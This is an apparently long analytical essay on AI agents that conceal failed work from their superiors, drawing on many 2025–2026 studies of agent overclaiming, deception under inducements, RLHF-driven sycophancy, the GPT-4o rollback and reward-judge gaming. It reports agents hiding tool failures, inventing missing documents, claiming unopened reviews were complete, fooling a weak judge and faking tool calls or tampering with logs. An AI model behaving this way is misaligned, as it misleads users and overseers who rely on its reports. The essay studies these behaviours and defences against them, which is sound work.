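Review works better when the reviewer can look up the answer and does so. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that could check drafts against companies' accounts, one line at a time. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything, and the reviewer switched from checking nothing to checking everything near the error rate at which the costs in its instructions made checking worthwhile. Wherever it checked, it found every planted error. Such a reviewer relies on the error rate it is given, so it may check nothing if a manager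 overstates the subordinates' reliability.

### Managers that send work back

A human manager can return an unsatisfactory report. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested whether this power helps a team of agents. Two teams with the same roles, models and data each wrote a report on 43 laptops, based on technical specifications and customer reviews. The manager agent could order up to two revisions in one team but could only comment in the other.

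A panel of five AI judges scored the team without this power slightly higher for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and for clarity. The team with the power processed 51.5% more text. Its first drafts were indistinguishable from the other team's reports, and the gap appeared only when the manager ordered a revision. Writers then kept most of the draft and added words such as "may" and "could". The final reports contained 53% more of these words.

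So the same kind of system can add doubt when a superior criticises its work and remove doubt when it paraphrases someone else's, without learning anything new about the facts in either case. A director who reads a cautious sentence can't tell whether the evidence was weak or the manager agent had criticised the work.

Agachan and colleagues treat the extra hedging as harm because the judges did, but some of it may have been justified. Their count of words can't distinguish honest doubt from evasion, and AI judges may mark down caution that human readers would value. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the team without the power in only 21 of 39 choices.

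They conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only offer an opinion. Their experiment tested only the second claim, because nearly every report in both teams had the specifications right, which left the managers almost no factual errors to catch. The court results and the reviewer that looked up accounts make the first claim plausible, but finding an error doesn't guarantee that anybody fixes it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten coding agents that checked their own work repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

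## AI agents that hide failed work, with and without incentives

An agent that fails at a task can still report success, and a senior agent or a human who reads only the report won't learn of the failure. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when a tool breaks or a file is missing.

They borrowed the idea from research on human subordinates who hide failures from their superiors to look good or avoid punishment. Their definition of "agentic upward deception" uses a function Φ, which equals 1 if a task looks successful and 0 if it looks failed. The function can take either the agent's final report, R, or the full record of its actions, τ. With g as the user's goal, upward deception occurs when

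Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Since Φ has only two values, this means the report shows a success and the record shows a failure. The definition does not depend on what the agent knew or intended, so it also covers an agent that misread an error message and reported success by mistake.

### Broken tools and missing files

Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics and arranged for each to go wrong in one of five ways. The instructions contained no pressure to succeed and no warning against making things up. An agent counted as honest if it mentioned the problem or said where its answer had really come from. The table shows how often 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, did neither.

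| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools could not open the file | Answered without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file did not contain the information | Answered without mentioning the gap | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file would not open, but a similar one was in the same folder | Answered from the other file without mentioning the switch | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
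| The agent had no tool for downloading a document | Did not mention the failed download | 72.1% | 30% to 97.5% |
| The document did not exist | Did not mention the failed download | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

In the last two kinds of task, some agents wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name. This happened in 22% of cases when the download tool was missing and in 45% when the document did not exist. In the second case, GPT-5 often wrote a file too, but it scored 0% because it labelled the contents as synthetic. Its developer, OpenAI, had taken specific measures against deception, but GPT-5 still failed to mention the missing download tool in 72.5% of cases.

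The agents' logs show more clearly than the notes in Liu's chains whether the writer knew what the report left out. In Liu's chains, the writer had usually never worked out the missing rule. One agent searched a file for the dose of a blood-thinning drug and logged "Dose found: None", then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

An error message can appear in an agent's log without influencing its report. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may treat an error message as a minor glitch because it arrives as ordinary text, with no instruction about how to respond. That could explain why an agent carries on with its task and never returns to the error. It is a poor explanation for the invented documents, because an agent that writes a document to replace one it couldn't download is already working around the failure.

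### Forms with no room for failure

Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as A, B, C or D, and an agent limited to those letters cannot report that it could not open the file. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for the three models that had concealed the most, and also tried other changes to the instructions. The table shows how often each model concealed the problem before and after each change. The starting rates differ because the changes applied to different tasks.

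| Change | DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus | Kimi-k2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the required format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Removed a second task that followed the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60% |
| Told the agent not to guess and to report anything unusual | 63.8% → 25% | 83.3% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

Removing the format reduced concealment by 22.5 to 40 percentage points, so the format caused part of the apparent concealment. Similarly, NASA's database lost foam strikes because it had no entry for strikes that managers had not declared anomalies.

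Guo and colleagues instead think a strict format implicitly pressures the agent to follow it at the expense of honesty. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because removing the format both gives the agent room to report the failure and relaxes the demand. To test them, researchers could keep the format and add one option, "the file could not be read". If concealment then fell as far as it did without the format, the missing option was the cause, and designers of reporting systems could easily fix that part of the problem.

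Limited space in the report can't explain the rest of the concealment, since the three models still hid between 47.5% and 72.5% of failures when they could write whatever they liked. The second task may have distracted agents from the failed download or given them another result to report instead. Removing it reduced concealment in two of the models and barely changed it in the third.

Directly instructing agents to report failures reduced concealment by 33 to 47.5 percentage points, which is a bigger improvement than Guo and colleagues suggest when they call it limited. But agents still hid failures in a quarter to a half of cases. If they had done so only because nobody had told them to report failures, the instruction should have almost eliminated the problem.

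### Files that nobody opened

Broken tools are a severe test and might make an agent behave unusually. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 newer models on tasks they could complete. Each task was to review a collection of files, for example to look for security faults in a billing program or to check a set of mathematical proofs. All the tools worked, and the files fitted within each model's working memory. The instructions put no pressure on the agent and asked it to report how it had scoped its review.

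Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent, or one of its subordinate agents, had read at least one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, 67.9% of reviews were incomplete. The researchers had also planted defects in the files and counted how many each kind of review missed.

| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
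| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said that the review was partial | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that something might be missing. Readers can learn very little from a claim of a complete review. If every agent that opened all the files also said so, 366 of the 775 claims were true, or 47%.

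Because the agents were asked directly about scope, lack of room is an unlikely reason for their silence. It is less certain than in the broken-tool tasks that they knew they had skipped files, because no error message tells an agent that it has skipped one, and an agent could lose count. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If miscounting were the cause, false claims should have been more common among agents that had only a few files left.

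Smyth and colleagues chose demanding collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates probably overstate how often it happens in routine work.

A separate experiment with 1,200 reviews compared agents that had to use subordinate agents with agents that were not allowed to. Those with subordinates were more likely to open every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap, and delegation made this worse for the Claude models. A senior agent may not know what its subordinates skipped, but it could still say that it has not checked, as a human manager in the same position should.

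### Errors that favour success

The broken-tool tasks can't be used for the direction test, because they contain no successes an agent could have left out. *AgentSWE* (2026) has a better comparison. In that study, coding agents built or improved other agents, and researchers checked their final reports against the logs and delivered files. Nine reports were contradicted by the records, and all nine claimed the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

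If a mistaken report were equally likely to overstate or understate the work, nine overstatements in a row would occur about once in 512 times. That figure probably exaggerates the evidence against carelessness, because agents that usually claim completion have more chances to overstate. Still, an agent that was merely careless should occasionally report a failure that hadn't happened.

Similar errors occur in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from developers' real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also classified a separate set of 339 such claims, each of which the agent had admitted or corrected after a user challenged it. Of these, 69% overstated the task's success.

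This share may be too high because users are more likely to notice a false claim of success when the program doesn't work. Many of the errors also look like ordinary carelessness rather than dishonesty. One agent merged a developer's changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another added four files to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

When users caught a false claim, dealing with it still took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time.

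Yang and colleagues also built a program that checks each claim in a report against the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model found only 60% when the researchers gave it the log and just asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims. So a senior agent could catch most such errors if its instructions described the kinds of false claim to look for, although it would have to read the log as well as the report. The researchers tested the program against their own labels, so the figures might be lower against another team's.

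### Adding a reason to hide

None of these experiments offered the agents anything for a good report. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the incentive test with 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, tools and files, but the second adds one of four inducements.

Pressure meant the threat of a bad consequence, such as an editor's warning that a missed deadline could lead to the agent's replacement. Incentive meant the offer of a reward, such as a higher ranking. Opportunity meant that false reports were harder to detect, for example when the agent was told that the system checked only whether an attachment was present. Conflict meant that honesty clashed with another demand, such as a department's instruction to preserve an earlier conclusion.

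The agents used tools and reported the results, wrote and tested code, or did long tasks in which new information required them to revise earlier records. The table shows how often another language model, acting as judge, rated the agents' behaviour deceptive without and with an inducement, for four of the nine models and on average.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
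| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.9% → 27.1% | 2.2% → 10.7% | 33.1% → 94.0% |
| Average of nine models | 9.8% → 51.3% | 9.7% → 37.3% | 31.3% → 87.0% |

The inducements raised the rate of deception for every model in every kind of task, as motivational loss predicts. Some of what was counted as deception in the long tasks without an inducement may be bandwidth loss, because an agent that has lost track of an update can leave a record uncorrected without hiding anything. But the updates were identical in both versions, so losing track can't explain the increase.

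Removing the inducement did not remove all of the loss, perhaps because the effects of past training remained.

In all nine models, agents were more deceptive when told that nobody would check closely. Simon described a similar pattern in subordinates, who were less candid when their reader seemed unlikely to find out. A company could therefore check reports against logs and tell its agents that it does so.

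Xu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, the only model they tested, deceived less often with four inducements than with one. They started with an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity in turn. Deception fell from 58.7% with the incentive alone to 19.3% with all four, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of the agent's logs contained safety warnings, so the combined inducements may have made the task look like an invitation to cheat. A modest bonus in an otherwise ordinary task may therefore be riskier than a crude instruction to lie.

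The benchmarks rank the models' honesty differently. Without an inducement, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of deception in the long tasks and Claude Opus 5 the highest. The order was nearly reversed in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, where GPT-5.6 Sol misled the reader in 95% of incomplete reviews and Claude Opus 5 in 59%, the lowest rate of the 12 models. A company that chose an AI intermediary based on one benchmark could easily choose the wrong one for its own reports.

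### Rewards that models say they prefer

These results suggest that agents pursue rewards, but another experiment casts doubt on that. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or lives saved in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking of each model's preferences predicted 94% of further choices.

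The models then did writing tasks, such as an essay or a summary of a grant proposal. The instructions said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece was selected as the best. In one version, the outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking, and in the other, near the bottom. Judges who could not see the offer preferred the piece written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

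The judges could detect better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal for effort, the judges preferred the resulting piece 76.8% of the time. The models responded to instructions, but not to a reward they had ranked highly.

The experiment measured writing quality, and an offer that doesn't improve an essay might still change whether an agent admits a failure. The outcomes on offer also benefited other people or advanced a policy, while some of Xu and colleagues' incentives offered success in the task itself, such as a better ranking. But the contrast suggests another explanation for their results, which is that an agent may infer from a mention of a ranking or bonus what kind of report the reader expects, and write it without pursuing the prize.

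Researchers could test this by attaching Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes to Xu and colleagues' tasks. A successful report would lead to an outcome near the top of the agent's ranking in one version and near the bottom in another. If concealment rose equally in both, the agents would be responding to the expectation of success, and a company would do better to reword its instructions than to change the size of the reward.

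### Salaries, criticism and rank

The closest thing to a career in these experiments is the job of manager in a game. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play 20 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the group split it equally. A manager could punish or reward the others. In some versions, the agents elected the manager every five rounds and could send one another private messages.

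Even when the manager earned no more than the others, Claude and Qwen sought the post through deals that the rest of the group could not see, such as a favour in return for a vote. Claude made 20 offers per 100 turns and Qwen made 12. When the manager earned five extra tokens a round, Claude made 23.8 and Qwen made 26. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which had made no offers without the salary, made between 1.4 and 7.2 with it. GPT-4o made none in either case.

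The prompt told each agent to maximise its own earnings, which probably explains why a few tokens mattered here when Zhou and Ackerman's rewards did not. The models are also older, each version of the game ran only five times, and Seyedin and colleagues don't report how much the results varied. The finding is still useful to companies, because instructing an agent to maximise a score gives it a motive similar to an employee's concern for their career.

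The models broke fewer promises in this game when punishment was public. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise when everybody could see whom the manager punished, but broke between 2% and 4.3% of them when punishment was anonymous. Differences this small could be chance. Among humans, the threat of punishment often has the opposite effect. The models may differ because the game's manager saw every contribution and could punish a broken promise without relying on anyone's report, whereas Mao's officials knew that Beijing couldn't see the harvest.

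Xu and colleagues' pressure condition more closely resembles career fear because it threatens the agent with consequences. In the tool-use tasks, pressure increased deception in all nine models, but it had the weakest effect of any inducement in seven of them. Offering a reward had the strongest effect in eight. Fear of criticism also mattered little in Reitzig and Maciejovsky's study.

A superior's criticism may matter more when it follows a failure. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Ozer and Nti on cheating in programming tasks. The only kind of pressure that raised cheating was telling the agent that its previous three attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticised them. It isn't clear whether the criticism or the record of failure had the effect. Telling some agents only about the failed attempts could separate the two.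 The experiment measured cheating on the work, which may not predict how candidly an agent reports that work.

Rank affects how language models respond in conversation. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher. Higher-status speakers persuaded their partners 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often, depending on the model. Their requests for harmful content also succeeded 2 to 3.7 points more often. A model that defers to rank might also soften bad news for a senior reader, but no speaker in these conversations had a failure to report.

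Agents may also soften the tone of bad news while keeping its content. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares more than 600 workplace emails and finds that those written by language models were mostly formal and empathetic, while human emails varied more. AI judges preferred the models' emails. A senior agent with the same preference could pass over an engineer's blunt warning in favor of a smoother message about something less serious.

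### Covering for other agents

An agent that protected a colleague from a report would be showing loyalty. *Trilemma* (2026) puts agents in a position to do this. Each agent works for a different employee, negotiates with the others about who takes which task, and sometimes has to choose between honesty and confidentiality.

In one case, the agent of an employee called Bob concluded that Carol's agent could take on a task but was refusing to. Bob's agent never said so publicly. It asked another participant, Dan, what to do, and explained only that Bob could not run the rollout alone. Dan would learn that the work had no one to do it, but not that a colleague had declined. Other agents in the same study did confront the colleagues they suspected.

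A human who did what Bob's agent did might be acting out of loyalty or only trying to avoid a quarrel, and the facts fit both explanations for the agent too. The study is also relevant to the mum effect, because it examines what the agent tells Bob when his colleagues are avoiding him. Like the message for Glenn Lester, this is unwelcome news about the person hearing it.

A senior agent can also protect a subordinate without any attachment to it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If a relayed claim is false, the user is misled just as if the senior agent had covered for the subagent.

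### What the developers report

Developers describe some of these problems in system cards, which cover a model's tests and known risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, the 2026 cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include a score for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. While monitoring its staff's use of the model, the company detected attempts to get around safety filters or network limits in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. That figure doesn't measure how often the model overstates its work, since the model can falsely claim to have finished a task without getting around any of those restrictions.

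*Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes dramatic reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. It also says that researchers who examined the model's internal states regularly found signs of concealment during rule-breaking, even when its written reasoning showed none. An investigator who applies the knowledge test only to written reasoning could therefore wrongly clear an agent.

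Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a newer model, OpenAI revised it to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The revision also expanded a section on the model's reasoning about how it will be graded. An agent that thinks about grading has a reason to write for the grader, and OpenAI has traced an earlier model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

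### Whether to call it deception

Researchers use different words for reports that overstate an agent's work. Guo and colleagues call them deception, although they accept that this can arise without any objective to deceive. Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the situation, so a false report alone is not enough. Smyth and colleagues prefer "overclaiming", and Yang and colleagues prefer "unfaithful reporting". Both groups test for it by comparing the report with the record.

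The weaker words seem right for most of this evidence. The agent that uploaded work to the wrong place and wrote "Done" meets Guo and colleagues' definition, but so would an honest engineer who made the same mistake. An agent that skips a file and claims a complete review may be doing more than making a mistake, but nobody has shown that its behaviour aims to mislead the reader.

We can still sometimes call an agent deceptive. We usually infer a person's intention from how they act in different circumstances, and we can do the same with an agent without settling whether it has a mind. If an agent reports a failure when the reader can check the work but omits the same failure when the reader can't, its report depends on what the reader is likely to find out. All nine models showed this pattern in Xu and colleagues' opportunity condition, and "deception" describes it better than "error".

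Whether a manager sees hidden failures as lies or mistakes also affects the remedy. A manager who suspects lying may add warnings and penalties, which won't help if the form has no place to record a failure. If the failures look like mistakes, the manager may give clearer instructions and stop checking, even though Guo and colleagues' agents still concealed a quarter to a half of their failures after clear instructions.

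The strongest case for saying that agents hide failures comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that agents expecting someone to inspect their logs had tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An investigator who compares a report with the log can't detect a concealed failure if the agent has altered the log too. The software that runs the agent therefore has to keep the log somewhere the agent can't write to.

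## Training for approval: the GPT-4o rollback and experiments with human raters

A protected log lets an investigator catch an agent that hides a failure. Software has no salary or reputation to protect, but training for approval may still teach it to hide failures, because a judge who can't see the work may prefer a cheerful report to an honest one.

### How approval selects for pleasing reports

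OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training steps. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on good answers written by people or by other models. They then give it prompts, rate its responses, and adjust it so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. When people provide the ratings, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People work too slowly to rate every response, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate their ratings, and it inherits the raters' weaknesses.

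Suppose an agent has failed at a task and can either admit it or report a success. The judge approves 20% of admitted failures, 90% of apparent successes and no detected concealments. If the judge checks a share p of all reports and checking always exposes concealment, a concealed failure is approved 0.9 × (1 − p) of the time. Concealing a failure is therefore approved more often than admitting it as long as p is below 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 78%. If the judge approved 60% of admitted failures, the threshold would fall to 1 − 0.6/0.9, or about 33%.

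The agent doesn't have to know any of these numbers. Suppose it hides 10% of its failures at first, by accident, and the developer trains each new version to imitate the approved reports of the previous one. The table shows the share of failures that later versions hide if 20% of admissions are approved.

| Version | Judge checks 30% of reports | Judge checks 85% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% |
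| After one round | 26% | 7% |
| After two rounds | 52% | 5% |
| After three rounds | 78% | 3% |

With 30% of reports checked and admissions approved 60% of the time, hiding would still grow, but only to about 11% after three rounds.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a related result about sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts. It shows that training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highly rated answers the model gave before training. In the example, concealments make up 10% of the original reports on failures but 26% of the approved ones.

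The percentages in the example are invented, but there is evidence that judges favour agreeable answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues analysed ratings collected by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Those ratings concern opinions rather than reports of failed work, so they support the direction of the effect in the example but not its size.

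### Workers who echo the boss

In economics, *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes a similar problem among employees. It models a firm that evaluates its workers by a supervisor's subjective judgement. The firm must reward workers to get them to put in effort, and that reward gives them a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* restates the model in simple terms. A supervisor wants to know a number, such as the best thickness for a pipe. He has a rough estimate, and a worker can get a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the right answer, the supervisor can base the worker's pay only on how close the two estimates are.

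Suppose the worker's pipe tests point to 16 millimetres, the supervisor's private guess is 10, and the bonus is $100 minus $10 for each millimetre between the worker's report and that guess. A worker who doesn't know the guess should report 16, because his own result is the best clue to what the supervisor thinks. If he learns that the guess is 10, reporting 16 earns him $40 and reporting 10 earns him $100, so he gains more from finding out what the supervisor thinks than from testing pipes.

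Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to forgo incentive pay so that workers stay honest, and that the urge to conform probably makes decision-making more centralised. Training for approval partly resembles this model.

The most important similarity is that the judge can't see the truth, though this depends on the task. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but to check a summary of a thousand messages, the judge would have to read the messages. The analogy is therefore closest for reports.

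A supervisor's opinion is easier for an AI model to discover than for Prendergast's workers, because users often type their opinions into the prompt. But the people who rated a model's outputs in training are usually not the people who later read its reports. The model can only learn what pleased the raters in general and apply it to what it can infer about the current reader.

Overcoming Bias objects that under the model, a boss should hide his opinion until the last moment, while real bosses tend to make theirs clear. The post suggests they do this because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. A company using an AI intermediary could avoid this problem by leaving managers' opinions out of the AI's instructions, which is easier than keeping them from an office full of people.

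The trade-off between effort and honesty also differs for an AI developer. Prendergast's firm can drop the bonus and accept less effort. A developer who dropped the ratings would lose much of what the model learns in training, but could rate the model's work and its report on that work separately. A firm could try that too, but its workers would know that the same employer reads both.

Competition may also matter. Nyman and Cummins model employees who compete for a ranking, and find that competition can turn them into yes-men, while individual contracts ease the problem. Raters in RLHF often choose the better of two answers, which is also a contest. But the competitors are answers, not employees with careers, so Nyman and Cummins's model gives developers a reason to compare rankings with individual scores, but no evidence about which would work better.

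The last difference is foresight. Prendergast's worker echoes the boss because he expects a reward, whereas the agent in the example hides more failures because its developer kept the reports that hid them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

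OpenAI attributes the flattery to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the simpler explanation that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

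This is the mechanism in the example at work in a real product, but it isn't a clean test. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, described its assessment as early, and gave no figures for the increase in flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and to have found differences that could explain the behaviour. Instructions may have caused part of the flattery. OpenAI changed them on Sunday night to reduce much of the harm quickly but still withdrew the model, which suggests that it didn't think they were the whole problem.

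OpenAI's account of its review process also describes a case of upward information loss. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It weighed the testers' impressions against these results and released the update. It later called the release the wrong decision.

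Nobody seems to have hidden anything. The testers' warning was based on an impression, and the process gave more weight to measurements. The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault, because it measured the same kind of approval that the company had just added to the training. A company would make the same mistake if it trained an AI intermediary on managers' ratings and then tested it by asking managers whether they liked its reports.

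### Raters who accepted wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes people worse judges of a model's work. The experiment used two small models that are now well out of date. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs.

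The researchers trained the first model in two ways, once with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. They rewarded the second model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

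Then 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more money for correct judgements.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
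| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were barely more correct but more convincing. The trained model invented statistics that raters found persuasive and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the rater's own tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

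Time limits probably explain some of the raters' mistakes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one would take about 15 minutes, and the raters had three. A reader who runs out of time misses things even when the sender is honest. If that reader's ratings also train the sender, the shortage of time leads the training to reward persuasive errors. Limited attention can therefore cause motivational loss as well as bandwidth loss.

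Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were really correct. Those models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect judge caused the problem, rather than training itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found serious faults, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model was never given the passage, so it couldn't reward correct answers. The software also cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they re-ran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

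They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the rating no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, though it didn't fall as the rating rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

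Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, and they re-ran only one of the three kinds of training. The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault, since the software cut off about a third of the problems. Wen told them that leaving out passages followed an earlier study, whose human judges didn't see the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

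So the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. It may be more relevant to upward reporting, where conditions that look like bugs in a laboratory are common. A director who rates a summary usually hasn't seen the work it describes, and an agent with a broken tool can't give a correct answer. If neither the writer nor the judge has access to the facts, training can only reward a report for sounding right.

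A later experiment with a newer model, described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), supports this. Researchers deliberately trained the model against a weak AI judge. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. Its accuracy rose according to the weak judge and fell according to a stronger one. Because the researchers chose a judge that a model could fool, the result doesn't show how common such judges are.

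### Whether this counts as a motive

These experiments don't settle whether training for approval gives software the motives that distort human reports. Some researchers think selection in training shapes a model's behavior as a career shapes an employee's, but without any fear. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) formally models an agent that wants only good ratings and whose picture of its raters is too simple to separate honesty from agreement. If the ratings are biased, its rational choice is to agree with everyone. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) interprets Prendergast's theory similarly and concludes that incentives, rather than flaws of character, turn honest employees into yes-men.

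After the GPT-4o update, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that the company had trained a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The agents that Xu and colleagues tested also hid more when told that nobody would check closely, as one would expect of an employee with something to hide.

Models that learn to cheat their reward in training may also misbehave in other ways. Anthropic found this in 2025, according to a summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute. Their own follow-up found low rates of such misbehaviour, though according to one discussion of it, wide error bars make some of the results hard to interpret.

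The opposing argument is that a trained habit isn't aimed at future gain. A manager who hides a failure to keep his job will change his behaviour when he learns that his new boss likes candour. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two models and 60 tasks, and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the agents succeeded. Changing the resources the agents received raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. The incentive result agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models did not write better for outcomes they preferred.

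Sycophancy can also depend on how a prompt is worded. The *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model agreed sycophantically in 93% of cases when the prompt had a casual framing, 5% when the framing was neutral and 2% when it was expert. That looks more like a habit tied to one kind of conversation than a calculation about what the reader can do for the model.

The evidence on foresight is less one-sided than it seems, because Su measured success at the task, not honesty about it. An incentive might change what an agent reports without changing its work. In Su's theoretical model, an agent that earns any bonus for unverified claims of success should always claim success, as in the example above with no checks.

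If the behaviour is a habit, it will continue after the reward stops, but the model won't look for ways round a new company check. It would learn those only through further training.

The other argument against calling it a career is that developers can change the judge. Economists disagree about whether Prendergast's conflict is unavoidable even for people. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that well-designed contracts can make a worker both put in effort and report truthfully. Developers have more freedom than employers because they can retrain a model or restore an old version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update within days.

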